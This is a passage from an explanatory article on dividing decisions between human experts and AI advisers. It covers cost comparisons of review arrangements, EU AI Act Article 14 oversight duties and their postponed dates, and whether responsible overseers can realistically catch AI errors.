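| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

Withholding some advice made people who were confident in their own skills more willing to accept the rest. Acceptance fell among less confident people, and although that fall could be due to chance, there is good evidence that the two groups reacted differently (p = 0.016). Their reactions depended on how skilled they thought they were, since their actual accuracy before seeing advice made no clear difference.

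Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired from constantly comparing their own judgement with the AI's. Confident participants reported less mental effort when the AI withheld some advice (2.1 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point effect.

The AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound, so the experiment measures how people react to missing advice but not the benefit of removing bad advice. A real system would mostly withhold advice on difficult cases, where people may want it most. The participants were members of the public, and professional advisers might react differently. If advisers resemble the confident participants, a tool for them might work better by advising less often, while a tool that clients use directly might need to answer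 every time.

### Is a second opinion worth its cost?

The choice between arrangements also depends on how much an error costs compared with an expert's time. For example, an organisation might have 1,000 cases, an expert who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Each expert review costs £50, and running the AI costs almost nothing.

Two of the rows below need further assumptions. In the AI-as-advisor row, the expert accepts good and bad advice as often as people did in the ten datasets described earlier. In the routing-by-confidence row, the AI is right on 95% of the 700 cases where it is confident, and the expert decides the other 300 and is still right 80% of the time. In the confirmation tree, a second expert judges the cases on which the first expert and the AI disagree.

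| Arrangement | Errors | Expert reviews | Total cost if an error costs £500 | Total cost if an error costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 200 | 1,000 | £150,000 | £1,050,000 |
| AI-as-advisor | 166 | 1,000 | £133,000 | £880,000 |
| AI alone | 150 | 0 | £75,000 | £750,000 |
| Routing by confidence | 95 | 300 | £62,500 | £490,000 |
| Confirmation tree | 88 | 1,290 | £108,500 | £504,500 |

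The tree makes 62 fewer errors than the AI alone but needs 1,290 reviews. It is worth the extra expense if an error costs more than about 21 reviews (1,290/62), or £1,040. If a person has to judge every case anyway, the tree should be compared with the expert alone. It makes 112 fewer errors than the expert and needs 290 more reviews, so it is worth the extra expense if an error costs more than about £130.

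Routing by confidence costs less than the tree in both columns. The tree makes only seven fewer errors but needs 990 more reviews, so it becomes cheaper only when an error costs more than about £7,100. A missed cancer may cost that much, but not an easily corrected mistake in a routine form.

These results can change a lot if the expert and the AI tend to make errors on the same cases. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred scans, both are as accurate overall as they are here, but they make most of their errors on the blurred half. The tree would then make about 131 errors in 1,000 cases, only 19 fewer than the AI alone, and an error would have to cost about £3,300 for the tree to be worthwhile. Sending the blurred scans to the expert would lead to 190 errors, compared with 150 for the AI alone, because the AI is more accurate on blurred scans too (72% right, compared with 64%). Low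 confidence therefore justifies passing a case to a person only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right.

The tree was less accurate than the AI alone on the recorded judgements in the six datasets described earlier. If the same is true of an organisation's own cases, accuracy alone does not justify using the tree, however serious the errors are.

The table also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple rules that each reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Under the first, the team says "yes" only if both the expert and the AI do. Under the second, it says "yes" if either does. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the expert and the AI are each as accurate with ill patients as with healthy ones.

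| Rule | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only if both say so | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| "Yes" if either says so | 3 | 288 | 291 |
| Confirmation tree | 9 | 79 | 88 |

Requiring both to say "yes" produces the fewest errors, because most patients are healthy, but it misses more than three times as many ill patients as the tree. A clinic that counted only total errors would therefore choose the most dangerous rule for ill patients.

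### What law and professional rules fix in advance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the law as amended up to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely on the system too much.

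These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, with a date for each of the two main groups of high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing whether someone qualifies for a loan
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices

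Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, links the postponement partly to delays in technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then.

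Article 14 sets few rules for how people and AI divide the work. Human oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but the article doesn't specify who should judge first or require a person to decide every case. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

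Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, according to the summary of Article 26 in Compliance Kit's guide for businesses, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A hospital couldn't meet this duty if it assigned oversight to a junior doctor who isn't allowed to overrule the system.

Much legal and financial advice falls outside the high-risk categories, but professional rules still apply. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 advises lawyers to verify generative AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might therefore check every citation in a court filing but only skim an AI's summary of a meeting. The opinion interprets model rules, and each state sets its own binding rules.

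An investment firm in the EU can let software assess suitability, meaning whether an investment fits the client's needs and circumstances. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the firm remains fully responsible for that assessment even if an automated system gives all or part of the advice.

### Can the responsible person actually catch errors?

A common objection to human oversight is that it can leave a person with the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. Suppose a doctor has to approve or overrule an AI's diagnoses for 1,000 patients. The AI gets 150 of them wrong, and the doctor overrules it 10 times. Even if the doctor is right every time, at least 140 errors get through. The doctor's signature makes the diagnoses look more carefully checked than they were.

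Berger and colleagues describe a paradox in the AI-as-advisor arrangement, where people keep the final say but can get worse at using it because they lose practice and come to accept the AI's suggestions by default.

Article 14 requires overseers to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the AI, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Doctors in the trial described earlier had learned to evaluate AI output critically, yet they still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained planted errors. Following the supplier's instructions may protect the overseer more than the client. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that how closely a person followed those instructions will matter if the system causes harm and somebody questions whether the system complied with the law.

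Organisations still have good reasons to make a person responsible for the advice. Clients need someone who can explain it, hear a complaint and correct a mistake. Liability can also give an organisation a reason to choose its AI carefully. A liability rule improved service in Erlei's experimental markets, where experts never misdiagnosed a problem. But liability is less likely to improve advice when the expert can't tell that the advice is wrong.

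An organisation can check how much control an overseer has before making them responsible. It can use its records to see how often the overseer overrules the AI and how often they are right to. It can also test the overseer on old cases where the AI made a known mistake, with the same information and time limit as in normal work. If the overseer misses most of these mistakes, the organisation can allow more time, provide information that the AI didn't have, or ask the overseer for a separate judgement instead of approval of the AI's.

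If none of this helps, responsibility should move to whoever can reduce the errors. EU investment rules already do this by making the firm responsible for an automated suitability assessment. When an organisation routes cases by confidence, no adviser sees the cases that the AI decides, so the managers who chose the model and set the threshold should answer for them.
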